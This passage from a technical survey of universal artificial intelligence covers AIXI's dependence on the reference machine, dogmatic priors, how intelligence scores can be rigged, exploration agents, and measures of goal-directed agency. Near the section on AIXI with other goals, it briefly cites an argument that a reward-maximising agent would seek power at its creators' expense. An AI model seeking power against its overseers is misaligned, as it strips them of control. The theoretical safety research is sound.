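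Leike adds that every environment in the agent's mixture must be an ergodic decision process, not just the true one. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, so this theorem gives AIXI no guarantee, even in a world where every mistake is reversible. For the theorem to apply, someone must exclude environments with permanent punishment from the mixture before the agent starts.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore by Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the part of the blend without the threat, so the agent will eventually act on an environment in which departing is safe. Leike proved that, for any prior, the value of Thompson sampling, averaged over chance, converges to the best value still attainable.

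This protection has a drawback when the prior is good. In the grids of *AIXIjs*, Thompson sampling with equal initial weights performed quite poorly compared with AIXI. It picked one square as the dispenser's location and acted on that guess for 10 to 15 steps, although four steps on a square were enough to rule it out with more than 99% confidence. Like other agents that never stop exploring, it can also fall into real traps.

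*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still presents the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why AIXI need not converge to optimal behaviour.

### Are these machines unnatural?

Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind both priors "should be considered unnatural". They also calculate upper bounds on the lengths of the translators between each rigged machine U′ and the ordinary machine U. Leike later added a third machine, on which the computable substitute for AIXI that Hutter proposed in 2000 fails.

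| Prior | Bits for U to imitate U′ | Bits for U′ to imitate U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(arithmetic) + constant | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest description of U. It appears in every row because each rigged machine is a modified copy of U. The other terms in the middle column measure the modification.

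The right-hand column supports the charge that the indifference prior is unnatural. To make AIXI indifferent for a million steps, U′ needs a million extra bits for every ordinary program, and it has no programs of a million bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural for this reason. Limiting translators to 1,000 bits would exclude every such machine for lifetimes of more than 1,000 steps.

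The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude in this way. For ε = 0.01, −log₂ ε is about 6.6, so 7 bits are enough. Such a machine is easy to describe. It reads the first seven bits of a program and runs the rest on U. If the seven bits are all zeros, it changes nothing. Otherwise, it sets all rewards to zero once the agent departs from π. Only one of the 128 possible seven-bit beginnings removes the threat, so AIXI values any departure at less than 0.008.

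In the other direction, the modification takes K(π) + K(ε) bits plus a constant. This is large if π is complicated, but "always take the first action" is about as simple as a policy can be. A limit on translator lengths would therefore tend to exclude machines that enforce complicated policies but admit those that enforce trivial ones. Even with ε at one in a billion, the threat takes only 30 bits, and translators between real programming languages are much longer.

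A better reason to call the dogmatic machine unnatural is that it makes a program shorter with a certain rule than without it. On most machines, an environment that punishes departures from π needs a longer program than the same environment without the punishment, because the program has to describe π and the penalty. On the dogmatic machine, the punishment adds nothing to the program's length, and removing it adds seven bits. One could require that removing a rule never lengthen a program on a natural machine.

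But ordinary programming languages also allow short programs that punish the agent. A program that crashes on unexpected input is often shorter than one that handles every input sensibly. In Leike and Hutter's framework, an environment that stops producing percepts gives no further reward, so a crash is equivalent to permanent punishment. Ordinary languages are still not dogmatic, because different programs would crash on different inputs and no single policy would be safe in all of them. A rule against short programs that punish the agent would therefore need careful wording to exclude the dogmatic machine without excluding ordinary ones.

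No limit in the right-hand column applies to the Gödel prior. Hutter's computable substitute runs only programs that it can prove, in a formal system such as standard arithmetic, do not overestimate the reward they will earn. Leike's machine runs every program exactly as U does, but at each step it also continues a search for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it ever found one, it would output a promised reward of 2, even though rewards never exceed 1.

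If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine behaves like U. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the false promise will never appear. The agent therefore cannot verify any program and has no policy to run. AIXI itself does not need such proofs, so this machine does not harm it. The proof-based agent can thus behave differently on two machines that agree on every program and every weight.

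Averaging over many machines does not remove the bad ones either, unless something restricts the weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved a more general version of the mixing lemma for prediction. If a list of mixtures and other sources includes every universal mixture, and each item has a positive weight that a program can approximate from below, then the weighted average is a universal mixture. Every universal mixture is also an average of this kind. Young concludes that if some universal machines are especially suitable for prediction, averaging with arbitrary weights cannot single them out. Müller's random walk failed to supply particular weights. Without some other reason to prefer certain weights, averaging replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of weights for all machines.

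## 2015 onwards: How far the score can be changed by choosing the machine

The universal intelligence score uses the same expected reward that AIXI maximises, so a machine that distorts AIXI's expectations can also distort the score. Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of machine can make AIXI score almost nothing, or bring a policy of doing nothing arbitrarily close to the highest score.

### Rigging the mixture rigs the score

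One can picture the universal mixture ξ as a lottery that draws an environment according to the weights and then lets the agent act in it. A policy's expected reward in the lottery is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the separate environments, and that sum is the score:

Υ(π) = sum over all ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

By the mixing lemma, replacing ξ with q × ξ + q′ × ρ gives another universal mixture, with extra weight on the environment ρ. The score changes in the same proportions:

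new Υ(π) = q × old Υ(π) + q′ × V(π, ρ)

A small shift in the environments' weights can reverse a close ranking. Suppose agent A scores 0.50 and agent B scores 0.49, and there is an environment in which B earns 1 and A earns 0. If every weight shrinks by 1% and that environment then gains 0.01, A's score becomes 0.4950 and B's becomes 0.4951.

Leike and Hutter's 2015 definition differs slightly from the one in the 2007 paper. It discounts future rewards, includes environments that may stop producing percepts, and accepts any universal prior as the weights. Because any universal prior is allowed, a single environment can hold 99.9% of the weight. With the 2007 weights, 2^(−K), even an environment with a one-bit program holds only half, which is why Hibbard's rigged machine gave each agent half of its value at chess.

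### A scale with an empty middle

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent's first action settles everything. Action α leads to a reward of 1 forever, and action β leads to a reward of 0 forever. This environment gets a weight of 0.999, and the ordinary mixture gets 0.001. A policy that scored 0.4 on the ordinary machine now scores

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.9994 if it starts with α

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 if it starts with β

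A deterministic policy scores above 0.999 if its first action is α and below 0.001 if its first action is β. Everything an agent does after its first action changes its score by less than 0.001. Only policies that choose the first action at random score in between. Choosing it by tossing a fair coin, for example, gives a score of about 0.5.

### AIXI near the bottom

The same environment can put AIXI at the bottom of the scale. The environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one that AIXI, as defined on some ordinary machine, would take, and a reward of 1 forever if it is any other. If this environment has a weight of 1 − ε and the ordinary mixture has a weight of ε, AIXI scores at most ε, because it earns nothing in the environment and at most 1 in the mixture. Any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε.

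Hibbard's earlier construction had to list every action that AIXI might take over many steps. Leike and Hutter need only the first action, which is a single bit if there are two to choose from, so their rigged machine is simple. If a program begins with seven zeros, the machine runs the remaining bits as usual, and otherwise it runs the rigged environment. AIXI then scores at most 1/128, or about 0.008, and its rivals score at least 0.992. As with the dogmatic machine, only a very strict limit on translator lengths would exclude this one.

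An AIXI defined on the rigged machine would start with a different action and get the top score there.

Leike and Hutter also proved a converse result, which keeps the measure's reference machine ordinary and rigs the one AIXI uses. The lowest score on the ordinary machine belongs to a policy that minimises expected reward. This policy plans as carefully as AIXI does. It would maximise expected reward if every reward r were replaced with 1 − r, so scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high.

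The policy with the lowest score is incomputable, and a dogmatic prior can only enforce a computable policy. But a finite table can store that policy's actions for the first 459 steps, which carry more than 99% of the weight if the discount is 0.99. A dogmatic prior with a strong enough threat makes AIXI follow the table for all 459 steps, so AIXI's score on the ordinary machine is within 0.01 of the lowest possible.

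The machine must contain the table or a program that produces it, and either might be very long. The proof shows that such a machine exists but not that it is simple, whereas the machine that gives AIXI a low score is simple.

### "Do nothing" near the top

For any computable policy, there is a machine on which its score is within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter's example is "do nothing", and their proof again uses the dogmatic prior. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0.3 on the ordinary machine and that ε is 0.01. The dogmatic mixture gives a weight of 1/2 to the environment with the threat and 0.005 to the ordinary mixture. As long as the agent does nothing, both predict the same rewards, so the policy scores

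0.5 × 0.3 + 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.1515

No other policy can earn more than 0.3 in the environment with the threat, because departing from "do nothing" there only forfeits reward. In the ordinary mixture, no policy can earn more than 1. The highest possible score is therefore at most

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.155

An agent that does nothing scores within 0.0035 of the maximum, although its score has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.15. A score can be near the maximum without being near 1, because the machine also determines the maximum.

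Coming within ε of the maximum proves little by itself, because simpler mixtures achieve it too. In each of the following examples, one environment has 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture has 1%.

| Environment with 99% of the weight | Resulting scores |
|---|---|
| Pays 1 forever, whatever the agent does | Every policy scores at least 0.99 |
| Pays 0 forever, whatever the agent does | Every policy scores at most 0.01 |
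| Pays 1 while the agent does nothing, then 0 forever | "Do nothing" scores at least 0.99, and a policy that acts at the first step scores at most 0.01 |

In the first two rows, every policy is within 0.01 of the maximum because the machine hardly distinguishes between policies. The last row is more damaging to the score as a measure of intelligence, because doing nothing outscores other policies by almost the whole scale. Such an environment can be built for any computable deterministic policy, since a program can compute what the policy would do and compare it with what the agent does.

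### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a property that does not depend on the weights given to environments. Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, so this can't be used to defend AIXI over other policies.

Suppose that some policy π fails the standard, so that a rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can reach. Call the first such history h, and build an environment that works as follows:

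- It produces the percepts in h, one after another, whatever the agent does.
- If the agent's next action is the one π would take, it pays 1 forever.
- If the agent does anything else, it pays 0 forever.

Both policies earn the same rewards during h, and afterwards π earns all the available reward and the rival earns none. If the discount is 0.99 and they first differ at step 101, π's value is higher by 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The rival therefore does worse than π in at least one environment, which contradicts the assumption.

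The environment is computable even if π is not, because the environment's program contains only one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so restricting the class to finite-state environments would not help if the agent cannot observe the states directly.

Without weights, every agent meets the standard of Pareto optimality. Balanced Pareto optimality restores the weights, but it is equivalent to having the highest Υ, so it depends on the reference machine in the same way. The results for the other standards that Hutter and his colleagues had proposed, in the class of all computable environments, are as follows.

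| Standard | Which policies meet it |
|---|---|
| Highest value in the true environment | Only a policy suited to that environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy |
| Balanced Pareto optimality, or highest Υ | AIXI, but only on its own machine |
| Self-optimizing | None |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | No deterministic policy |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Some policies that keep exploring, but not AIXI |

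Leike and Hutter conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". AIXI still maximises expected reward under its own prior, by definition. It also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but so does a dogmatic AIXI that follows a bad policy forever.

### What a fixed machine preserves

Even given the 2015 results, every policy has exactly one score on a fixed reference machine, so any two policies can be compared.

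The order of the choices also matters. Leike and Hutter's proofs start with a policy and then construct a machine around it. If a tester publishes a machine before anyone submits an agent, nobody can tailor the machine to a particular agent. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about prediction: once a sequence is given, one can choose two universal machines whose probabilities for it differ by any ratio. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because the theorem's constant is fixed only once the two machines are chosen.

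Fixing a machine in advance prevents deliberate rigging, but the machine could still favour a particular first action by accident.

The theorems prove that bad reference machines exist, but they don't show how much scores or rankings would vary between ordinary machines, such as those based on two common programming languages. The AIQ experiments give only indirect evidence on this, because they used variants of a single language.

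### Accepting that the measure is relative

Leike and Hutter themselves responded by regarding AIXI as "a relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the machine, a view they credit to Sunehag and Hutter. They still thought that AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI. That is defensible if the standard specifies the machine. Otherwise, two researchers could each build an AIXI using a different reference machine, and each AIXI could score almost nothing when measured with the other's machine.

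Much later work fixes one reference machine without discussing the choice at length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, for example, notes that universal machines are not unique, then assumes a fixed one throughout. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a single machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people can converge on because it stands out. Researchers could still write programs in any language and would account separately for the interpreter that translates it. The paper argues that, with a suitable shared machine, the hidden constants in its results stay small and the specific choice matters little.

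This argument works for bounds on learning, where a small constant matters little. It is weaker for Υ, because a few bits can reverse a ranking. A shared machine would make everyone's scores comparable, but agreeing on one would not show that it measures intelligence better than another.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates how changing the machine affects predictors that learn from data sampled from a universal mixture. If the complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the change in complexity, and the other from rescaling the weights to add up to 1. A predictor trained under one machine's prior keeps the same form of guarantee under the other's, with a constant that does not depend on the environment or on how long the predictor runs. But the paper acknowledges that such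 constants may be large, and for c = 10 the factor is already about a million.

*From AGI to ASI* also accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and treats this partly as an opportunity. Someone who thinks the class of all computable environments is too broad could choose a machine that favours the relevant ones, which is gentler than excluding the rest. As a possible remedy, it suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor or agent on it.

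*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that if a learner can consult a finite body of data, one can build that data into another universal machine and get the same learner. Training on data from interesting sources is therefore a way of choosing a machine. It is probably a better way than picking a language by taste, though someone still has to decide which sources are interesting.

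*From AGI to ASI* also states that, given the same training data, AIXI must eventually outperform more specialised algorithms as a set of benchmarks grows broader and approaches the Legg–Hutter score. This holds if the benchmarks' weights approach those of AIXI's own machine. If they approach the weights of the machine that punishes AIXI's first action, broadening the set does not help AIXI, because that machine also gives every computable environment some weight.

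### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration, which leaves the biases of its prior uncorrected. One remedy is BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore described in 2013. It acts like AIXI most of the time, but when it expects that exploring could teach it enough about the environment, it spends a whole planning period gathering information. The amount it must expect to learn shrinks over time, so it never permanently stops exploring.

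Under a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the agent believes with about 99% confidence that departing from the enforced policy would lose it all future reward. It expects to gain only about 0.08 bits of information by finding out whether this is true. AIXI values that information only for the reward it might bring, so it never departs. BayesExp departs once its threshold is low enough, and so finds out whether the belief is true.

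BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever reference machine is used, so its mistakes become rare over time. Leike and Hutter identify weak asymptotic optimality as the only standard on their list that is nontrivial, achievable and independent of the machine.

The guarantee requires a discount that keeps the agent's planning period short compared with its age. The discount 1/k² is unsuitable because it makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age, so each full period of exploration would take up a fixed share of its life so far. Weighting step t by e^(−√t)/√t avoids this. At step 10,000, the agent then gives half its weight to roughly the next 140 rewards, and at step 1,000,000 to roughly the next 1,400.

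#### What exploration costs

If the threat is real, BayesExp loses everything, even though it had estimated a 99% probability that its action would lead to this. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that "it itself knows to very likely be extremely costly or dangerous". The standard does not count the disaster against BayesExp, because no policy could do better once the agent is in the trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* calls its own negative results about such agents "bleak" for research on safe exploration.

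Exploration can reduce total reward even without traps. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.999. One of the other 100 always pays 1, but nobody knows which, and the rest pay nothing. An agent that searches for the best machine by trial and error wastes about 50 pulls on average and then gains only 0.001 per pull, so it needs about 50,000 pulls to make up the loss. Over 100 pulls, it earns about 50, while an agent that stays at the first machine earns 99.9.

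Weak asymptotic optimality also cannot replace Υ for ranking agents, because an agent either meets it or does not. Any finite delay is irrelevant, so an agent that does nothing for a billion steps and then switches to BayesExp still meets it. With a discount of 0.99, that agent has practically the same Υ as one that does nothing forever.

Exploration also doesn't protect an agent's Υ from a reference machine chosen to lower it. The environment that punishes AIXI's first action can punish the first action of any deterministic policy, including one that explores later. BayesExp's guarantee is about its long-run behavior, but Υ also includes the rewards at the start.

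### Exact scores and infinitesimal differences

Nobody can calculate Υ on an arbitrary machine, but on some specially built machines almost all of the sum cancels out. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (2024), Alexander and Pedersen used such machines to calculate exact scores for some simple agents. They let rewards range from −1 to 1, so scores can be negative.

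Their calculations start from the dual of an environment, which is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent is self-dual if reversing the signs of all its rewards would not change its behaviour, as is true of any agent that ignores its rewards. A self-dual agent therefore earns opposite totals in an environment and its dual. On a symmetric machine, an environment and its dual always have the same complexity. Alexander and Hutter had already proved that self-dual agents score 0 on such a machine, because these opposite totals cancel in pairs, as they do in the AIQ test.

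Alexander and Pedersen break the symmetry for a single pair. Given an environment μ that differs from its dual, they build a machine that works as follows:

- The program "1" runs μ.
- The program "01" runs the dual of μ.
- A program that begins with "001" runs its remaining bits on a symmetric machine.

The environment μ has a weight of 1/2 and its dual has a weight of 1/4. All the other environments still cancel in pairs for a self-dual agent, so its score is

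Υ(π) = 1/2 × V(π, μ) − 1/4 × V(π, μ) = V(π, μ)/4

Suppose the environment μ gives a reward of 1 at the start and 0 from then on, whatever the agent does. Every self-dual agent then scores exactly 1/4. Exchanging the programs "1" and "01" changes this score to −1/4. An agent that always does nothing can therefore score 1/4, 0 or −1/4, depending on which of these machines the tester uses.

#### The Garden of Eden

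Alexander and Pedersen then choose an environment, the Garden of Eden, that exposes a different weakness. The agent starts with a reward of 1, receives −1 the first time it takes a forbidden action, and receives 0 at every other step. Its total reward is therefore 1 if it never takes a forbidden action and 0 if it does.

One agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1% at every step, and another takes it with probability 99%. Both ignore their rewards, so both are self-dual, and their scores on this machine depend only on the Garden of Eden. After 100 steps, the first agent still has its reward with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the second, the probability is 0.01^100, or 10^(−200). But the 2007 score uses the total over an endless life, and each agent eventually takes the forbidden action with probability 1, so both score exactly 0, even though the first is the better choice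 for any finite number of steps.

Alexander and Pedersen attribute the problem to the real numbers, which they consider too coarse to represent the difference. They instead use the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. They keep the entire sequence of an agent's scores after 0, 1, 2 and more steps, rather than taking the limit as the number of steps grows. Each such sequence defines a hyperreal number.

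They compare two sequences step by step, and the sequence that is larger at a majority of steps counts as the larger one. A mathematical object called a free ultrafilter determines which sets of steps count as a majority, and no finite set ever does. In the Garden of Eden, the careful agent's expected total is larger after every step except the first, where the two agents are tied. The careful agent therefore gets the higher score, although both scores are infinitesimal.

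The hyperreal score does not reduce the dependence on the machine. Alexander and Pedersen proved that, on any given machine, it differs from the ordinary score by less than every positive real number. It can therefore change the ranking of agents only by breaking ties. If changing the machine lowers an agent's ordinary score from 1/4 to −1/4, its hyperreal score falls by the same amount, up to an infinitesimal.

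It also requires choosing an ultrafilter. Suppose two agents have the same ordinary score, but one is ahead after every even number of steps and the other after every odd number. Under some ultrafilters the even numbers form a majority, and under others the odd numbers do, so the winner depends on the ultrafilter. The proof that free ultrafilters exist does not construct one. Alexander and Pedersen reply that the ordinary score is already incomputable, and that a simulation over many finite runs would favour the careful agent, as their score does.

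They also anticipate the objection that their machine is too contrived to matter. They conjecture that scores on more familiar machines contain similar paradoxes, but cannot give an example because the sums are intractable. The conjecture is plausible, since the Garden of Eden is a simple environment with some weight on every machine. But on an ordinary machine, the two agents would probably differ in other environments too, and those differences could separate their scores without any infinitesimals.

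Discounting removes the paradox more simply, as Alexander and Pedersen acknowledge. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the careful agent's expected total in the Garden of Eden is about 0.50 and the other agent's is about 0.01. The problem therefore affects the 2007 definition but not the 2015 one. Alexander and Pedersen keep the undiscounted total because they accept Legg and Hutter's reasons for avoiding a discount.

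## 2012–2023: Measuring agency relative to a utility function

On a symmetric reference machine, every agent that ignores its rewards gets the same score, at the midpoint of the scale, even though some of these agents could be very capable. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that does whatever leads to the most paperclips. It might teach itself metallurgy and build factories, but if it ignores its rewards, its Υ on such a machine is the same as that of an agent that acts at random.

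This seems wrong, just as it would be wrong to call the paperclip maximiser stupid for making few staples. Legg and Hutter wanted a concept of intelligence that was not "limited to any particular set of senses, environments or goals". Υ covers many goals, but pursuing a goal raises an agent's score only in environments where doing so earns reward.

### Building the goal into an environment

A defender of Υ can reply that an environment can reward anything a program can recognise, including paperclips. The paperclip maximiser does very well in such an environment. But Υ also includes environments that reward other things. Suppose two environments have the same weight and each lasts 100 steps. One gives a reward of 0.01 for each step in which the agent makes a paperclip, and the other gives 0.01 for each step in which it doesn't. Three agents compare as follows.

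| Agent | Pays for paperclips | Pays for no paperclips | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Makes a paperclip half the time, at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Starts with paperclips, stops if they earn nothing | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The paperclip maximiser ties with the random agent again.

The paperclip maximiser's low score is harder to accept than Deep Blue's, because Deep Blue is unable to do other things and the paperclip maximiser is only disinclined to. It can cope with unfamiliar surroundings, and it would make staples well if that led to more paperclips. Υ combines the ability to achieve a goal with the ability to adopt whichever goal the rewards favour, and building more goals into the environments does not separate the two.

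Another idea is to score agents on how well they acquire things that help with almost any goal, such as energy, money and knowledge. Paperclip and staple maximisers would both score well, since both need power stations. But such a score would partly measure how ambitious an agent's goals are, so it would underrate agents whose goals require little. For example, an agent that only has to answer one mathematical question doesn't need a power station, and one that wants to stop existing as soon as possible has no use for anything that lasts.

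### Agents inside their environment

A more direct solution is to state the goal separately from the environment. A utility function, written U, is a rule that assigns a number to each complete history and so states what an agent is taken to want. (With U now standing for a utility function, M will stand for a reference machine.)

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, used a utility function in a measure for agents that are part of their environment. Their main concern was realism. They point out that an agent built to maximise Υ would compute forever and never act, so they combined Υ with Stuart Russell's notion of bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program that a given computer can run.

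The agent gets a fixed number of computation steps per action and a fixed amount of memory, which holds both its code and its data. If it misses the deadline, a default action takes effect. The agent outputs the program it will run next along with each action, so it can rewrite itself.

Orseau and Ring then give the environment access to the agent's memory. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the one the agent will run. Such an agent can predict that its owners will upgrade it or that something will damage it. AIXI cannot represent these possibilities, because its formula places it outside the world.

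In the final version, the environment also does the agent's computing. No separate time limit is necessary, because the agent gets as much computation as its surroundings provide. The value of a history is

V(history) = sum over next states of ρ(next state | history) × [γ × u(longer history) + V(longer history)]

Here ρ gives the probability of each next state, which includes the agent's own code. The function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the longer history, which is the old history plus the next state. The weight of the current step is γ, and the weights of all steps add up to 1. The best agent is the starting program of at most l bits with the highest value, where l is the amount of code the programmers are prepared to write. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long.

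Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same local rule. The agent is a square block of cells, and a pattern inside it is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them. If 100 steps count equally and the heart survives for 40 of them on average, the agent scores 0.40. The agent's code doesn't have to refer to the heart or its value, because the utility function is part of the measure.

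This removes the privileged role of reward, but someone still has to supply both u and ρ. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior for ρ, biased by knowledge that seems relevant. They also observe that an environment containing the agent's code can give one particular agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment can single out an agent before it acts, whereas Leike and Hutter's rigged environment could punish AIXI only after its first action.

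### AIXI with other goals

Several researchers had suggested other utility functions for AIXI-like agents by 2014. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, for example, look for surprising observations instead of reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gave the general theory. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function in the universal mixture, and the environments need not produce rewards. Wyeth and Hutter were motivated partly by safety, and they cite an argument that a reward-maximising agent would seek power at its creators' expense, however the creators administered the rewards.

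Not every utility function has an optimal policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing gives 0.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring U to be continuous, meaning that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because a history in which the agent waits a million steps and then presses has utility almost 1, while the history in which it waits forever has utility 0. An optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

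They also had to decide what happens when an environment stops producing percepts. Ordinary AIXI then gets no further reward, but a general utility function has no such default. One option is to treat the missing probability as a chance of death and give every finite history a utility of its own. Another is to treat it as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst continuation.

These options can rank policies differently. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but ends the interaction half the time before paying. Rewards count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 under either option. If the end is death, always taking the risk is worth

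2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

If the missing probability is ignorance, the worst continuation pays 1 at every step, because this environment has no lower reward. The risky policy then gets at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 for each step at which the interaction is still going:

1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 4/3

The risky policy is worse under the first reading and better under the second. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would give zero reward and both readings would give 2/3, which explains why the question rarely came up for ordinary AIXI.

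Wyeth and Hutter's agent shows what ideal pursuit of a given goal looks like. Like AIXI, it still depends on the reference machine.

### Counting agency in bits

Expected utility is a poor measure of an imperfect agent because its scale is arbitrary. Doubling every utility doubles the expected utility without changing the preferences attributed to the agent. A measure of agency needs a unit that does not depend on this scale.

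In the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization power by ranking all possible outcomes by preference, finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and taking minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of 2/8, or 2 bits.

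Yudkowsky noted that the same idea works for plans if one compares their expected utilities. Applied to policies, it gives a measure of agency relative to a fixed U. Let V_U(π) be the expected utility of policy π in the universal mixture. Then

agency of π for U = −log₂ Pr[ V_U(π′) ≥ V_U(π) ]

where π′ is a policy drawn at random from a simplicity prior, under which policies with shorter programs turn up more often. If a random policy has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of doing at least as well as π, the measure is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. Each further bit halves the chance.

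The white and black buttons from the section on AIXI can illustrate the calculation. Utility is the total reward over two steps, and the environments again have weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose only four policies exist, with the following chances of being drawn.

| Policy | Chance | Expected utility | Chance of doing at least as well | Agency in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, then adapt to the result | 1/8 | 1.04 | 1/8 | 3.00 |
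| White, white | 1/2 | 1.00 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Black, white | 1/8 | 0.92 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Black, black | 1/4 | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |

The adaptive policy beats pressing white twice by only 0.04 in expected utility but by more than 2 bits in agency. The measure depends on how rare it is for a policy to do this well, not on how much better it does. Multiplying all utilities by ten would not change the last two columns.

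A paperclip maximiser now gets a high score if U counts paperclips and probably a low one if U counts staples. A simple policy cannot score highly, whatever the utility function. If a program of n bits computes π, a random draw produces π with a chance of at least 2^(−n). The chance of drawing a policy that does at least as well as π is therefore also at least 2^(−n), so π's agency is at most n bits. For example, if "always press white" has a 5-bit program, no utility function can give it more than 5 bits of agency.

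An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, since rich people also achieve unlikely goals. Comparing policies answers this better than comparing outcomes, because every policy in the draw faces the same environments with the same actions available. If an environment includes a large bank balance, every policy starts with that money.

Another commenter warned against treating the number of bits as evidence that an optimiser exists. If every real optimiser achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits would be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 times. Likewise, a policy's score of 10 bits measures how well the policy serves U, not the probability that anything inside it is aiming at U.

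### Every policy is optimal for something

The formula requires a utility function U, but we may not know what an unfamiliar agent wants, or whether it wants anything. Being optimal for some utility function and some prior does not show that a policy is goal-directed, because every policy meets that condition, as can be proved in two ways.

The easier way to make a policy π optimal is to choose a contrived utility function. If U is 1 for every history in which the agent acts exactly as π would, and 0 for all others, then π is optimal in every environment, even if π does nothing, as a rock does.

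The other way to make π optimal is to keep an ordinary goal, such as reward, and choose a contrived prior. A dogmatic prior makes π the best policy if it gives enough weight to environments that severely punish any deviation from π, even if π looks foolish under other priors.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar problem. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Describing a system through its goals is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description, including the description of the goals. This suggests subtracting the complexity of the goal and the prior from the credit given to the policy.

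According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues approached the question probabilistically in 2018, comparing the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is "just a device". Their agents have utility functions drawn from a simplicity prior and sometimes act at random. The 2024 paper proposes a measure of how far a system can be seen as optimising a goal, where the goal can concern any variable in a causal model.

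If we subtract complexities and require a policy to be much more complex than the goal and the prior that explain it, it seems that no optimal policy can qualify. Any optimal policy can be described as "the best policy for this goal and this prior", which is barely longer than the descriptions of the goal and the prior.

The difficulty disappears because that phrase describes the policy without computing it. K(π) is the length of the shortest program that produces the policy's actions. The universal mixture is incomputable, so there may be no program that can find the best policy for it, even when the goal can be stated in a few bits. A short explanation can therefore account for a policy that only a long program, or no program, can reproduce.

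### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, used this gap to define goal-directed intelligence in May 2020. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some utility function U and some prior ζ satisfy the following condition. For every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on U under ζ,

K(π′) ≥ D(ξ‖ζ) + K(U) + g

The left side is the length of the program for a competing policy. K(U) is the complexity of the goal. The term D(ξ‖ζ), a form of relative entropy, measures in bits how far the attributed prior ζ departs from the universal mixture ξ. If ζ gives ξ a weight of 2^(−k), then D is at most k bits. The condition therefore requires the program for every policy that matches π to be at least g bits longer than the explanation of π.

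Kosoy at first thought that the definition also had to count the computing resources a policy uses, but then realised that the incomputability of the mixture made this unnecessary. The version that counts them is still of interest because real agents have limited resources. It adds the length of a policy's program to the logarithms of the time and memory the policy uses during setup and while running. Taking logarithms puts these quantities on the same scale as program length. Searching all n-bit strings takes about 2^n steps, whose logarithm is n, so finding an n-bit answer by brute force adds about as much to the total as storing it in the program.

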